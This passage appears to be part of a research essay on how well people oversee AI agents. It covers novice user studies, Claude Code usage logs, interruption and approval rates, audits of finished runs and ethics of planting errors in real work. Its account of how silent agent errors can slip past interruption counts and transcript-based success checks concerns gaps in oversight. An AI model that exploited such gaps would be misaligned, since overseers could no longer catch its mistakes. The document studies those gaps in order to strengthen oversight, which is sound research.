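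Users find it hardest to follow what agents are doing when the record is long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The biology team also debated how much of the scientific method to include in the agent's prompt. With a detailed prompt, the agent might not have to think for itself, while a sparse one revealed the agent's assumptions. The brief for a user study raises the same problem. Participants learn from it that the laptop needs 65 watts, but a user at home would have to remember this or look it up. Researchers could instead put the figure on a label and record whether participants check it.

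This team's job was to find agents' mistakes, and they reviewed runs only after the runs had finished. Researchers can use their cases to help choose which errors to plant in a study, but not to estimate how common such errors are or how often ordinary users miss them.

### Where novices lost track

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026, first appeared September 2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das observed 31 people who had never used an agent. Each person did two tasks of up to 20 minutes with Operator or Manus, a similar agent that can browse the web and control a computer. Each task was to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend 2,000 dollars on personal or professional development.

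Fourteen participants encountered at least one operational error in Operator, such as a website blocking it as a bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise that it had failed. Some blamed their computer or their own ignorance. Some participants also misunderstood requests to take over. When Operator prompted one participant to sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought they now had to make the slides themselves. Participants also struggled to find the important steps in long logs where every entry looked alike.

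Even so, average scores on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, ranged from 70 to 91 for the six combinations of task and agent. Operator got its lowest score for making slides, a task in which presentation websites often blocked it. The ratings reflected some of the trouble, but a researcher could not learn from a score of 70 that users were unable to see whether the agent was still working.

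These products are dated. OpenAI has since made Operator part of ChatGPT Agent, and a current agent may report a blocked page clearly. The number of people who ran into errors is therefore weak evidence about agents today. Confusion about whose turn it is to act may last longer, because an agent that needs a password still has to hand control to the user.

The interviewer also regularly asked participants what they thought was happening. At home, nobody would have prompted them to look, so they might have noticed even less. Shome and colleagues planted no errors and did not measure how many people caught mistakes, so their study is most useful for deciding what to test.

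### What usage logs record

Usage logs cover many more people than any laboratory study, and those people are doing their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, up to early 2026. A turn runs from the user's prompt until the agent stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the peak in January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Most turns were shorter than the charger purchase, but a few were longer than many laboratory sessions.

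New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead emphasised that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

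The figures also have other possible explanations. Under the default settings at the time, new users had to approve each action and so had less reason to interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may have given the agent harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. Anthropic has since made an automatic classifier the default way to approve actions, so new users now start under different conditions.

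Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to give missing context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had already received enough help in 7 per cent. If the 32 per cent also applies to experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns.

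*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns but pushed back in 45.7 per cent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Roughly nine in ten of their reactions therefore came after the agent had stopped. Counting only interruptions would miss most of this oversight, and a laboratory study of live interruptions tests the rarer kind. A language model classified the messages, and the developers were early adopters, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

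Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, attributes around 70 per cent of planning decisions to users but only 20 per cent of execution decisions. Replacing a 65-watt charger with a 45-watt one is an execution decision, which users mostly left to the agent. Each prompt led to about ten actions, and the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

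These figures exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so the logs may leave out many of the runs that nobody watches. The logs also record only part of how people work with several agents. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent passed at least one task to another agent. However, a user may also have several sessions open at once, and a log of single sessions does not show how the user divides attention among them.

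### What a missing interruption can mean

If a user does not interrupt, the agent may have done everything correctly, the user may have had good reason to trust it without looking, or she may have missed an error. The log looks the same in all three cases. An invented example with two teams shows how much this matters. It assumes, for simplicity, that users interrupt only when there is an error.

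| | Turns | Turns with an error | Interruptions | Interruption rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 5% | 83% |
| Team B | 1,000 | 250 | 50 | 5% | 20% |

The logs would show the same interruption rate for both teams, although team A misses ten errors and team B misses 200. Approval rates are just as ambiguous, including the 93 per cent that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports for permission prompts.

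Measures of success that rely on the transcript can have the same problem. In its study of expertise, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged it successful and it had at least one hard sign of success, such as passed tests, a matching code commit or the user's explicit approval. A silent error can leave all of these signs in place, and if the user misses the error and thanks the agent, that adds to the evidence of success.

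The share of an agent's code that users keep is also hard to interpret. When the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, users kept 65 per cent of what it produced, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have been better suited to the task, or users may have examined it less closely. Their security scans suggest less scrutiny, since code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security problems per committed line as code from the shared sessions. But the two kinds of session may have involved different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that users checked the code less.

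### Auditing finished runs

To interpret a lack of interruptions, someone has to count the errors users could have caught. A company whose staff buy supplies through an agent could do this by reviewing completed purchases.

1. Draw a random sample of finished runs, including runs in which the user did nothing.
2. Show independent reviewers the user's request and the trace, one turn at a time, so that they judge each turn before they see her reply.
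3. Ask them to mark every error, the moment it became visible and the last reversible moment.
4. Compare these marks with the log, and record whether the user corrected each error in time, too late or never.

The fourth step needs a rule for what counts as a reaction. The rule that *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses for recorded coding sessions could be adapted. A message counts if the user corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it or redirects it because of what it did, but not if she gives the next instruction, answers a question or adds information the agent could not have had. For an audit, reviewers also have to link each reaction to a particular error, because a user may complain about the delivery date and still miss the wattage.

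Suppose the company has 10,000 finished purchases. Users reacted in 1,000 of them and did nothing in the other 9,000. Reviewers read 100 runs from each group, and no run contains more than one error.

| | All runs | Errors in 100 reviewed runs | Corrected in time | Estimated errors overall | Estimated timely corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reacted | 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 600 | 450 |
| User did nothing | 9,000 | 4 | 0 | 360 | 0 |
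| Total | 10,000 | | | 960 | 450 |

Users corrected an estimated 450 of 960 errors in time, or 47 per cent. Counting only the runs in which users reacted would give 75 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on the four errors found in 100 quiet runs. With a sample that small, the true share of quiet runs with errors could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.8 per cent, and this uncertainty alone puts the catch rate between about 30 and 61 per cent. If reviewers read 500 quiet runs and found 20 errors, the range for the catch rate would narrow to between 39 and 54 per cent. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the quiet runs.

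Reviewers miss errors too. If two people review the same runs separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 18, with 15 in common. The second reviewer found 15 of the first one's 20 errors, or 75 per cent. If she found the same share of all errors, the total is 18/0.75 = 24, one more than the 23 they found between them. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to find tend to be hard for the other.

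Reviewers also need to know the subject and what the user wanted. A reviewer without training in biology would probably have accepted the one-fly analysis, and the mistake may be in the prompt itself. Asking users about a few runs soon afterwards helps. A user who says "I saw that it was 45 watts, but it was for my phone" noticed the wattage and had a reason to accept it, so this is not a missed error.

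In software, there may be no single last moment when an error can be reversed. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses an outside component and then builds further code and tests on it. A developer can still reverse the choice later, but the longer they wait, the more work must be redone. Reviewers could record how many hours it would have taken to undo the error when the user reacted. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, deliberate pauses and later review, partly using recorded sessions and agent traces, but have no results yet.

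The audit can then test the laboratory result. If 60 per cent of participants caught a wrong product in the laboratory but only 25 per cent of staff do so at work, the log may show that most staff never opened the trace. In that case, the interface may still work for people who open the trace, and the company has to find a way to get the others to open it. To compare two interfaces at work, the company can give each to a randomly chosen half of its staff and audit both halves.

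Privacy limits who can study everyday use. Anthropic could not manually inspect the user data behind its autonomy study, so it had a model classify the sessions. An audit needs users who agree to let reviewers read their runs, and these users may be more careful than those who refuse. The public sessions in *SWE-chat* partly avoid this problem, but they cover only coding by developers who chose to publish their logs.

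### Planting errors in real work

An audit may take months to find enough natural errors. Planting errors in real work would be faster, and researchers would know exactly which errors each user had a chance to catch. But it would mean deliberately giving people a faulty tool for work that they or others depend on.

The first risk is that nobody catches the error. A wrong charger costs 40 dollars, but a planted defect in a program could reach customers. The researcher therefore needs a safeguard that works even if the user does nothing. For the charger, the software could hold the order at the payment step, show the usual confirmation and buy the correct model a few minutes later. The researcher should plant only errors she can reliably undo. This limits field tests to harmless errors, and users may treat a purchase they can return differently from one they cannot.

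Asking for consent can affect the results because a warning makes people more alert. One compromise is to ask staff in advance whether they accept a small number of harmless planted errors over the next three months, without saying when. The researcher explains each error soon after it has served its purpose. People may check more carefully in the first weeks, so later errors are more informative. Employees may also feel unable to refuse a request from their employer, so someone outside management should run the test, keep individual results from managers and let people withdraw without giving a reason. Researchers should not plant errors that could affect customers or colleagues who rely on the work and never agreed to the test.

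Planted errors also change what the researcher is trying to measure. If one purchase in fifty is already wrong, planting one more in every fifty doubles the error rate. Users who discover a planted error may trust the agent less, or dismiss the next real mistake as another test.

If an error is too dangerous to plant in live work, the researcher can copy one of the user's past runs into a separate test system, insert the error there and ask the user to review the run. She will probably be more alert than usual because she knows it is a test. But the files, the goal and the length of the run come from her real work, and an error such as a deleted customer record affects only the copy.
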